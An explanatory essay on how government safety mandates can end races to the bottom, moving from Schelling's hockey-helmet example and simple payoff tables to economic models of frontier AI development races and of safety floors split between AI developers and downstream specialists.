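# Government regulation as a remedy for races to the bottom in safety

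## What a race to the bottom in safety is, and how a rule can end it

A race to the bottom in safety is competition in which each party lowers its safety to keep up with the others, until all of them are worse off than if none had done so. Firms can fall into such a race over testing, maintenance or staffing, and so can workers and sports teams. A common remedy is a mandate, a legal duty backed by a penalty, that binds every competitor at once. The standard example comes from ice hockey, where a league, not a government, made the rule.

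### Hockey players without helmets

In 1969, shortly after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a stick to the head, Newsweek looked into why professional hockey players still went without helmets. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), opens with the magazine's findings. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. Many players thought a helmet would make them less effective, and others feared ridicule from opponents. Don Awrey was so shaken by seeing Green that he said he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but according to Schelling, television viewers in Boston knew he still did not. Another player, whose name was not given, called it foolish to play without a helmet. He said he did so "because the other guys don't", and that "nobody would mind" if the league made everyone wear one.

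A hockey player can favour a helmet rule and still choose to play bareheaded, because the two decisions involve different comparisons. When he dresses for a game, everyone else's headgear is already settled, and going bareheaded gives him a small edge because he sees and hears a little better, stays cooler and looks more intimidating. When he considers a rule, he compares a league in which everybody goes bareheaded with one in which nobody does. No player has that edge over the others in either league, so only the injuries differ. EconPort's *Why do hockey players support helmet rules*, a classroom exercise, presents the choice as a game between two teams whose odds of winning are the same whether both wear helmets or neither does.

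A 2005 column about Schelling in the Taipei Times applies the argument to work. Riskier jobs pay more, and parents may take them to afford a house near a good school. But if all parents do this, they only bid up house prices, and half the children still attend schools in the bottom half. Economists usually infer what people value from their choices, but the column suggests that the rules people support may be better evidence when rewards depend on relative position.

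A rule can also change how others see a choice. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look like a coward, but Schelling points out that nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing a batting helmet the league requires. So a helmet rule removes the ridicule as well as the competitive disadvantage.

The National Hockey League made helmets mandatory for new players in 1979. According to The Hockey News' *Helmet Holdouts*, the rule applied to anyone who entered the league after June 1 of that year, while players who had signed a professional contract earlier could opt out by signing a waiver. Hockey Blog in Canada's *A No-Bucket List* (2015) reports that the list of players who opted out for the first season ran to three pages. The last player without a helmet retired after the 1996–97 season.

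The real history is more complicated than the parable, because some people did object to a helmet rule. Gray, in *NHLers Oppose Mandatory Helmet Rule*, quotes the coach Don Cherry, who complained that the league had "taken the identity out of the hockey player", and the Chicago defenceman Doug Wilson, who thought he played better without a helmet. According to EconPort, team owners had also been unenthusiastic about a rule because they worried that players who all looked the same would be harder to market. The evidence that most players wanted a rule is thin and rests largely on one anonymous man's account of his colleagues. The Taipei Times column says that players almost always favour helmet rules in secret ballots, but it cites no ballot.

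An even bigger problem for the hockey example is that helmets had already spread widely before the rule, with only about 30 percent of players going bareheaded in 1978–79, the season before it. This fits what the anonymous player said, since a man who goes without a helmet "because the other guys don't" might well wear one once they do. Schelling separates cases in which the better outcome sustains itself once people expect it, such as driving on one side of the road, from cases in which each person is tempted to break away even when everyone else complies. The first kind needs little more than an announcement, but the second needs an enforceable contract, coercion or some other way to tie each person's choice to everyone else's. Hockey seems to have had some of both. The case for regulating safety among firms rests mostly on the second kind, which a small table can illustrate.

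### Two firms and a fine

Suppose two firms, A and B, are each about to release a similar product. Each can be careful and test its product fully, or be hasty and skip part of the testing to get ahead. The numbers are profits in some convenient unit.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A is hasty** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

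Haste gives A 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if B is hasty, so A does better by being hasty whatever B does. B faces the same numbers, so both firms are hasty and get 2 each. This outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A firm that became careful by itself would drop from 2 to 1. Both firms would prefer the top left cell, where they are both careful and get 3 each, but it is not an equilibrium because either firm could get 4 by switching to haste. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

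The result comes from an externality, a cost or benefit of someone's choice that falls on others and that the price does not reflect. Pollution is the textbook example. Schelling used the word more loosely, for any situation in which one person cares about another's choice or has to adapt to it, and the table has many externalities in his sense. When A switches from care to haste, A gains 1 and B loses 2, whatever B is doing, and A has no reason to count B's loss.

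Now let the state require careful testing and fine a firm that skips it. Such a requirement is a safety floor, a minimum level of safety that the law requires. Write F for the fine and p for the chance that inspectors catch a hasty firm, so that haste carries an expected cost of p × F. Against a careful rival, haste now brings 4 − pF, compared with 3 for care. Against a hasty rival it brings 2 − pF, compared with 1. In both cases care becomes the better choice as soon as

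p × F > 1.

A fine of 5 with a one-in-ten chance of detection doesn't deter carelessness, because the expected fine is only 0.5. If the chance rises to three in ten, the expected fine is 1.5, which is enough. Both firms are then careful, and each gets 3 without ever paying the fine. The penalty makes each firm better off because it deters the other from being careless.

Below the threshold, the firms remain hasty because haste is still more profitable for each of them. They now also pay fines, which leaves each with 2 − pF. Safety does not improve. The state collects some money, but a weak rule leaves the firms worse off than they would be with no rule.

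The threshold of 1 depends on the payoffs in the table. If a firm that was hasty alone would get 9 instead of 4, the expected fine would have to exceed 6 to keep it careful when its rival is careful, so a race for a very large prize needs a heavier penalty. If inspectors sometimes fine a careful firm by mistake, with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q) × F > 1, because a fine gives firms no reason to be careful if careful and hasty firms are fined equally often. The rule also has to apply to both firms. If it applied only to A, then A would be careful and get 1 while B stayed hasty and got 4.

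### Better off, but who?

The move from 2 each to 3 each is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Its net benefit, meaning total gains minus total losses, is also positive, at 2. But a change can have a positive net benefit without being a Pareto improvement, because some parties may lose. In Schelling's vaccination example, if the best outcome overall has nine-tenths of the population vaccinated, somebody has to decide who carries the small risk of the vaccine and who is protected without it. In some of his cases, the largest total for the group leaves some members with outright losses unless the winners compensate them.

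More important for regulation, the table covers only the two firms. It leaves out customers, workers, bystanders and companies that do not exist yet, so its numbers would be the same whether a safety floor helped or harmed society overall. Suppose that haste would have brought customers a useful product a year earlier, and that they value that year at 3 in total. With the floor, the firms gain 2 and customers lose 3, a net loss of 1, even though both firms would gladly agree to it. Suppose instead that customers do not care about the delay, but that hasty products injure passers-by, a harm valued at 5. The floor is then worth 7 to society, and it would be worth having even if the firms lost a little by it.

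Schelling warned in a footnote that people who escape a prisoner's dilemma by disciplining themselves have solved only their own problem, and that they may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or conspirators organising a monopoly. Two firms that agree to keep prices high also escape a prisoner's dilemma, at their customers' expense. This is why antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to compete less, and why the claim that a safety rule benefits "all parties" means little until someone lists the parties. Very few rules would pass a strict Pareto test, which requires that nobody affected be made worse off. The helmet rule of 1979 came nearer than most because a waiver exempted established players who disliked it, but newcomers who would have preferred to play bareheaded had no such option. Advocates of most safety rules have to argue that the total benefits exceed the losses,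 and give some account of who bears those losses.

### What a state can do

Governments have many tools besides fines for skipping tests. *Standards* specify what a product must achieve or how a firm must make it. *Licences* require firms to get permission to do business, so the state can refuse a firm or shut it down before anyone is harmed. *Inspection* sends officials or outside auditors to check what a firm is doing, and it largely determines p in the formula above. *Disclosure* rules require firms to report risks and accidents so that customers, investors and regulators can react. *Liability* legally obliges a firm to pay for harm it has caused, which gives it a reason to count injuries to others among its own costs. *Taxes and subsidies* make risky conduct more expensive or safe conduct cheaper, but let the firm choose how much of each it wants. With *public projects*, the state pays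 for safety directly, for example by building a lighthouse or funding research that every firm can use.

### Comparing a real rule with a real alternative

In *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Harold Demsetz (1969) objected to comparisons like the one between the bottom right cell of the table, the market with all its faults, and the top left, regulation that works perfectly and costs nothing. In what he called the "nirvana approach", an analyst finds a gap between an existing arrangement and an ideal and concludes that the existing arrangement is inefficient. Demsetz wanted analysts to compare arrangements that could actually exist. They could still use an ideal as a yardstick, but only if they measured every practical option against it. The reason, according to Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021), is that self-interested legislators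 pass a policy and self-interested regulators carry it out, so a textbook remedy for a market failure is only the start of the discussion. The same post adds that this does not make every policy self-defeating.

Judging a safety rule means comparing the version a legislature would probably pass and an agency would probably enforce with what would happen without it. Suppose that paperwork and delays reduce each firm's payoff by 0.4. Each firm then ends up with 2.6, which is less than the ideal 3 but more than the 2 it would get from racing. If the reduction were 1.5, each firm would end up with 1.5 and would be better off racing, so only gains to outsiders could justify the rule. The comparison should also include the cost of inspectors. Even without the rule, courts, insurers, customers and the firms' own caution may already make firms somewhat safer. But the comparison must be realistic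 about the market too, and it would be unfair to the rule to compare a clumsy agency with a market in which reputation punishes every careless firm.

This discipline is hard to follow in practice. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, observes that Demsetz's famous article on property rights, published two years before his attack on the nirvana approach, purported to compare several institutions but examined only one. Cole calls it a perfect example of the error.

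### Why people fear such a race in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, built by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The fear is that each company will shorten its safety work to release first, while outsiders bear much of the damage from a dangerous model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), lists loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks, and says that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make them worse. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but that competition at home and abroad and the pursuit of profit stand in the way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also describes an opposing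 pull, in which companies copy a rival's good practices to avoid losing recruits to it. Formal models of AI races give more varied results than the two-firm table. The companies have also tried voluntary restraint.

By the end of November 2026 the companies sounded much like the anonymous hockey player. OpenAI proposed shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, and on the same day Amodei asked for a law, arguing that only a legal mandate could ensure that everyone complied. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports both appeals and the reply of David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council. Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, which means that a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and startups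 cannot. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) had already dismissed the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law as a ruse. The leading companies' appeals are decent evidence that a rule would suit them. If Sacks is right about the costs, the same rule could give two large firms a payoff of 3 each and keep a third from ever entering the market.

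## How competition lowers safety, and when it does not

In the two-firm table, each firm did better by rushing, whatever its rival did. Real firms that are careless also lose customers and have to pay damages, and a bad enough accident could ruin them along with everybody else. Economists have modeled AI races to work out when such losses outweigh the gain from being first. Their answers differ a good deal, mostly because of a few assumptions about who suffers the harm and what the loser of the race ends up with.

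### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that later work on AI races starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is "enmity", or how much they mind losing.

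Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. In equilibrium, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ / (e × n), or full safety if that ratio is above 1. When µ and enmity (e) both equal 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk drops to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five.

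In this model, when two teams can see each other's capability, the risk rises from a half to two-thirds, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

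### Does the number of firms matter?

In Armstrong's model, the only drawback of safety for a team is that it may fall behind in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms divide the same pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

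When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it safely and nothing to its rival, that a catastrophe costs each firm 20, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever builds it. Building AGI is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is going ahead, a firm that stays out can expect −8, while one that joins in has an even chance of the prize and can expect −5. The expected loss from catastrophe is 8 in both cases, so only the prize affects the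 firm's choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with methods that financial economists use to value investments a firm can postpone, and calls the range in which this happens the "suicide region".

Giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but the effect on safety depends on the critical number. In a market with fewer firms than that, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend part of them on safety, whereas in a more crowded market they make AGI more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce safety in a concentrated industry. If one company can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down as well, unlike in the two-firm table, where one firm's care never changed the other's best choice.

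A year earlier, one of the three economists had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models players who each choose how powerful to make their own version of a technology. The most powerful version sets the risk of catastrophe for everybody, and each player's chance of winning depends on its power relative to the rest. A lone developer is more careful than two competing ones, but adding competitors beyond two makes the race less reckless, at least if the players value victory much less than they fear catastrophe. In the simplest version of the model, if the players are otherwise equal, making a technology 1 percent more powerful raises its developer's chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points against one rival but only about 0.09 points against nine, while the catastrophe it risks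 is equally bad in both cases.

The two results can both be right because the models have different set-ups. In Polborn's model, players can be safe without spending money if they are willing to accept a weaker product. In the later model, safety and speed compete for the same staff and computing power, which seems closer to how AI companies work. Even so, the safety of an industry can't be inferred from the number of firms in it. The models agree that one developer would be safer than two, but they agree on little else.

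Firms may also slow down voluntarily. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can adjust their speed continuously, from a complete pause to a full sprint, while the level of capability that the world can handle safely rises at a steady rate. Once the leading firm passes that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Two equally capable firms both pause if they are only a little beyond the safe level, and both race if they are far beyond it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper that compares several of these models, adds that in Fudenberg and Koh's model low risk sustains endless racing, high risk rules it out, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, teams were safer when capabilities were hidden, probably because those teams choose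 only once, whereas firms that can watch each other over time know that a rival can respond to a burst of speed by speeding up too.

### Releasing too early, or too late

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, modelled how two firms decide when to release products they have already built, and found that competition can make them release too early, too late or at the right time.

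The model has two periods. Each of the two firms has a product but does not know whether it is safe. If a firm releases its product in the first period, everyone learns by the end of that period whether it is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm pays damages and withdraws it. A firm can instead test its product during the first period and then decide whether to release it. The test never gives a false alarm, but it may miss an unsafe product. A firm that released a safe product in the first period keeps more than half of the market in the second, even if its rival then enters, because data from its users have improved the product and customers find it hard to switch. The two firms' risks are correlated because AI companies build on similar methods, so if one product is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too.

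Choi and colleagues compare what the firms do with what would maximise their combined profit. They define a race to the bottom as both firms releasing in the first period even though their combined profit would be highest if both waited.

Suppose that two firms share a market worth 100 per period if their products are safe, and that unsafe products cause 100 in damages. The products are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that they are unsafe is 52 percent, and testing is perfect. Releasing before the test then brings in 48 on average and costs 52, a loss of 4, so the firms would be better off if both waited. But if releasing first raises a firm's share of the later market from 50 to 60 percent, this head start is worth 10 if the products are safe, or 4.8 on average. That exceeds the loss of 4, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. Since both release early, neither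 gets a head start, and they share the loss.

If the first mover keeps only 55 percent, the head start is worth 2.4, which no longer justifies bearing the full early loss of 4 by releasing alone. But if its rival is releasing, a firm that also releases bears only half of that loss and avoids a disadvantage worth 2.4. Both firms releasing is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both waiting. Choi and colleagues call the bad equilibrium, in which both release, a race driven by "fear of missing out", since each firm rushes only because it expects the other to. At 53 percent, the head start is worth about 1.4, which is less than half of the early loss, so both firms wait.

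Firms have more reason to race when their products' risks are correlated, because a head start matters only if both products turn out to be safe. If the risks were independent, the chance that both are safe would be 23 percent instead of 48, and a first mover with 60 percent of the market would gain 2.3 instead of 4.8. Racing would then no longer be certain, but would depend on what each firm expects of the other.

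Firms can make the opposite mistake, waiting too long, when tests are poorer and they can learn from each other's accidents. Suppose the chance of an unsafe product rises to 59 percent and testing catches only 80 percent of unsafe products, while the first mover's share stays at 60 percent and the two products are still alike. An early release by either firm would show both whether the technology was safe, and their combined profit would be 23, compared with about 20 if both waited. But the firm that went first would expect only 6.6, while the other would learn from the release and expect 16.4. Each firm can expect 9.9 if both wait, so neither goes first.

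As the risk rises, the market therefore tends to move from races to the bottom to too little early release, and then to a zone where no firm would release early and waiting also maximises the firms' combined profit. If damages equal one period's profit and both periods are weighted equally, this last zone begins at a risk of about 73 percent. The risk at which races to the bottom give way to too little early release depends on the first mover's advantage. It is about 55 percent if the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market, and about 64 percent if it keeps 90 percent. These boundaries leave out races driven by fear of missing out, which can also occur at higher risks. Better testing has no simple effect, because it changes both what the firms do and what would be best for them.

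These percentages are high because the damages assumed in the model are modest, so they should not be taken as a description of AI products. If an unsafe product cost its maker 99 times a period's profit, releasing early would lose money on average whenever the chance of the product being unsafe exceeded 1 percent. A greater weakness of the model is that firms choose only when to release, not how much to spend on safety. The comparison with combined profit also leaves out the public, although Choi and colleagues show that society would also want both firms to wait if the harm to society is large enough and the two periods count equally. They conclude that well-set liability could align the firms' joint interest with society's, but that direct rules on release may still be necessary to stop the firms from racing each other.

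### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, with each player running a company. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more in that round, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose safe development and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose unsafe development. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and neither player knew when it would end. The company in front at the end won 100 units, and the players split the prize if they tied.

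A setback could wipe out the winner's earnings. Its probability rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices were about equally common at 60 and 90 percent. The researchers later added a 10 percent group to test their model's prediction that differences would appear at lower risk. In the analysis of play from the second round on, neither the 60 nor the 90 percent group differed significantly from the 10 percent group.

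The payoffs suggest one reason. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a player who also plays safe ties and earns 59. A player who is unsafe just once wins the whole prize, and even in the 90 percent group the chance of a setback is only one in ten, so the expected payoff is about 99. If both players are unsafe throughout, each can expect only about 7 in that group. Players therefore had a strong incentive to be a little less safe than their opponent at every level of risk, much as in the two-firm table.

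Fernández Domingos and Han did not find the effects they expected, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The clearest pattern was imitation. Among players who had just been safe and were level with their rival, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. The paper takes its title from the idea that falling behind makes people unsafe, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among players who had just been safe against a safe rival, those who were ahead played more safely, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

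The researchers had not predicted these patterns, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The study also cannot show that competition makes people less safe, because every participant had a rival and there was no group of lone developers for comparison. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the worry about frontier AI is largely about harm to others. The experiment does offer some evidence that carelessness spreads from one competitor to the next, even among people with no particular taste for risk.

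### When customers reward safety

Competition can also push safety up. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. An agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations loses reputation or pays a penalty. A rival with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from it. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than would be best for the industry's total profit.

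In Tsoy's main model, the supplier pays nothing for accidents but still gains from safety, because its customers, the agencies, will pay more for a safer AI model. One improvement serves all of them, so the supplier's safety spending tends to rise with the number of customers. More intense competition between the customers does not always increase that spending. When their products become closer substitutes, their profits shrink, and a supplier that charges by the amount of text processed may then spend less on safety. The supplier may also spend less than would be best for the industry, because it has to bargain over fees and collects only part of the benefit of its safety work.

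Tsoy's result is about competition between businesses that *use* AI. His main model has only one supplier, so it cannot show what happens when several developers race one another. He also limits the result to ordinary errors, excluding catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly separates everyday failures from catastrophes. It argues that fierce competition should produce a lot of safety work on everyday failures, because that work is hard to tell apart from work on quality, but that AI companies neglect research on rare and extreme disasters. It cites a growing number of reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those reports are anecdotal, but the reasoning is plausible, because customers soon notice a chatbot that invents refund policies but cannot tell that its maker skipped a study of something that might go wrong once in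 a thousand years.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, raises a different objection. It accepts that catastrophe is what matters but argues that most people model the race as the wrong game. The essay replies to writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that agreements to hold back from superintelligence would be extremely unstable because the temptation to break out is too great. It considers two sides that can each build or pause, and shows that which game they are in depends on how likely they think catastrophe is.

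The table uses the invented numbers from earlier to show one side's expected payoff. A safe win is worth 10, losing the race is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −20 to each side.

| Chance of catastrophe | Neither builds | It builds alone | Both build | Only the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 7 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.5 | −1.25 | −5 |
| 40% | 0 | −2 | −5 | −8 |

At 10 percent, both sides prefer a race to a mutual pause, so they face no dilemma, even if the rest of the world disagrees. At 25 percent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each does better by building, regardless of what the other does. At 40 percent, building alone is worse than a mutual pause, so a side would pause if it were sure the other would. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who settle for a rabbit when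 they doubt one another. It has two equilibria, one in which both sides pause and one in which both build.

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at the probability of catastrophe where building alone has an expected value of zero. If winning is worth W and a catastrophe is worth −D, that probability is W / (W + D). It is one-third if a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad. The essay notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. With such figures, a mutual pause could hold without punishment, as long as each side could verify that the other was complying.

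This view is closer to that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues than it sounds. The 40 percent row is the example used earlier to show why firms might race for a prize with negative expected value. The essay stresses that such racers could stop together, while the economists stress that none of them will stop alone. Both are true, and whether the racers stop depends on what each expects the other to do. Schelling drew the same distinction between choosing which side of the road to drive on and resisting a constant temptation.

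However, the case for an easy agreement has two weak points. The first is that the sides may disagree about the risk. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent is playing the game in the top row even if its competitors are playing the one in the bottom row. In Polborn's model, the player who values victory most determines how reckless everyone is expected to be, and a single company that is optimistic about the risk could have a similar effect here.

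The other is that companies choose how carefully to build as well as whether to build. In the 40 percent row, when both firms build, each expects −5. If one firm shortens its testing, the chance of catastrophe might rise from 40 to 41 percent and that firm's chance of coming first from 50 to 60 percent. It would then expect about −4.7, and its rival about −5.8. If the rival does the same and the risk rises to 42 percent, each expects −5.5. Each firm gains by cutting its testing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both cut. A stag hunt over whether to build can therefore include a prisoner's dilemma over how carefully to build.

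The effect of competition on safety depends on the decision and the hazard. Competition should improve safety where customers can see the failures and take their business elsewhere, but reduce it where the harm falls on everyone and a small lead is very valuable. The value of a lead in AI is disputed. Choi and colleagues point to user data, switching costs and AI that helps to build the next AI as reasons a lead could be valuable, but they also cite the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that the advantage from data may be weaker where rivals can get the same data or where a product soon stops improving with more of it. Firms have less reason to cut their testing if leads are short and easy to close. If leads last, even companies that would honour a verified pause may need the threat of a penalty before they test as thoroughly as they would all like.

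## How a safety floor can help every firm it binds, or backfire

Many AI products pass through two companies. A large developer trains a general-purpose model, and a smaller specialist adapts it for one line of work, such as summarising doctors' notes. Both can make the product safer, so a legislature that wants a safety floor has to decide which to bind. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the common advice to identify, as precisely as possible, the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. For medical software, that actor may well be the specialist, because it knows medicine.

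In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) analyse a game between a developer and a specialist. They find that some safety floors make the product safer and both firms richer, while others backfire, leaving the product less safe than it would be with no rule. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer argues that asking which single actor is best placed misses the point, because a duty on one company changes what the other does.

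### The developer moves first

The developer brings the technology to a safety level g. The specialist then raises it to a final level s, which cannot be lower than g. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so the first improvements are cheap and later ones are expensive. Customers pay more for a safer product. Revenue is r × s, and the developer receives a share δ of it. The payoffs are

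Developer: δ × r × s − a × g²

Specialist: (1 − δ) × r × s − b × (s − g)²

where a and b measure how expensive safety is for each firm. Before either firm invests, a regulator may announce a minimum for g, for s or for both. Penalties are strict enough that nobody ignores a floor, but either firm can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

Suppose r, a and b all equal 1 and the firms split revenue equally. The figures below are calculated from the paper's formulas with that split held fixed.

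The specialist earns half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds. Adding x units costs x², so the marginal cost is 2x, and the specialist stops at x = 0.25, where the marginal cost equals the 0.5 it earns per unit. It adds this amount however much safety the developer has added. The developer can count on this, makes the same calculation and also adds 0.25. The final product has a safety level of 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

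Even on commercial grounds, a safety level of 0.5 is too low, because each firm pays the whole cost of its own safety work but collects only half the revenue that work creates. A single company that owned both stages would raise safety to 1 and earn 0.5, while the two separate firms together earn 0.375.

### How a weak floor lowers safety

Now suppose the law requires a final safety level of 0.4, below the 0.5 the product already reaches, and puts no duty on the developer. Without the law, if the developer invested nothing, the specialist would add its usual 0.25 and the developer would earn only 0.125. With the law, the specialist has to provide the full 0.4 by itself. It still does so, because this costs 0.16 and brings in 0.2, leaving a profit of 0.04. The developer collects 0.2 without spending anything, more than the 0.1875 it earned before. So it stops investing, and safety falls from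 0.5 to 0.4.

Laufer compares this to a food safety law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers can relax their own checks because they know the restaurants must inspect everything.

In the example, a floor below 0.375 has no effect, because half of such a small revenue is not enough to tempt the developer. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. The damage is greatest just above 0.375, where the product loses about a quarter of its safety. A floor of 0.5 or higher cannot backfire, because it requires at least as much safety as the market was supplying. The harmful range starts at 0.45 if the developer gets 20 percent of revenue, and at about 0.30 if it gets 80 percent, because a developer with a larger share has been doing more of the safety work and so has more to withdraw.

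The paper's first theorem generalises the example. Whenever two firms with costs of this form each receive part of the revenue, some floor on the specialist alone backfires. If the floor is just below the level that the firms would reach anyway, the developer can let safety slip to the floor, losing almost no revenue but saving a substantial part of its costs. With a floor of 0.49, the developer gives up 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625. The specialist's earnings fall from 0.1875 before the law to about 0.005.

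The theorem shows that a harmful floor always exists in this game, but not how often legislatures would choose one. They would have to set the floor within a fairly narrow range, although that is easier than it sounds if they tend to write current practice into law with a little slack.

A floor can backfire even if the firms renegotiate the split once they know the rule. Laufer and colleagues simulated this in 49,686 games, using three standard theories of how bargainers divide a gain, and backfiring occurred under all three. A rule that binds both firms can also backfire. With floors of 0.1 on the developer and 0.45 on the final product, the developer does just 0.1 and the product ends up at 0.45. According to the revised version of Laufer and colleagues' paper, a floor on the developer alone never backfires, because no firm further down the chain is required to make up for what the developer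 leaves undone.

The harm can also spread across industries, since one general-purpose model serves many of them. The revised paper gives an example with three specialists, who might work in healthcare, law and finance. A common floor on the specialists alone lowers safety in all three fields. When the developer must also meet a floor, the least safe of the three products improves and none gets worse than it was without regulation.

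### Two floors as a commitment device

Stronger floors give very different results, as the table shows for the same example.

| Floor on developer | Floor on final product | Final safety | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
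| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Floors of 0.5 on the developer and 1 on the final product double safety and raise each firm's payoff from 0.1875 to 0.25. They produce the outcome a single owner of both stages would have chosen. Floors of 0.8 and 1.6 make the product safer still, but both firms would prefer no law. If the floor on the final product were above 2 and the firms shared the work equally, they would abandon the product.

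The firms cannot reach the better outcome by promising each other to do more. Suppose the developer invests 0.5 because the specialist has promised to bring the product up to 1. Once the developer has invested, the specialist does best by adding only its usual 0.25. It then earns 0.3125, compared with 0.25 if it kept its promise. The developer is left with 0.125, less than if it had not relied on the promise. The developer expects this, so it invests 0.25 from the start. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the two-firm table, except that the firms move in turn.

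A law that binds both firms removes the temptation. Economists call this a commitment device, because it makes a promise credible by penalizing anyone who breaks it. The law must set a floor for each firm. If only the specialist has to meet the strict standard, the developer invests about 0.29, just enough to keep the specialist from walking away, and takes all the profit. If only the developer has a floor, the specialist makes little effort.

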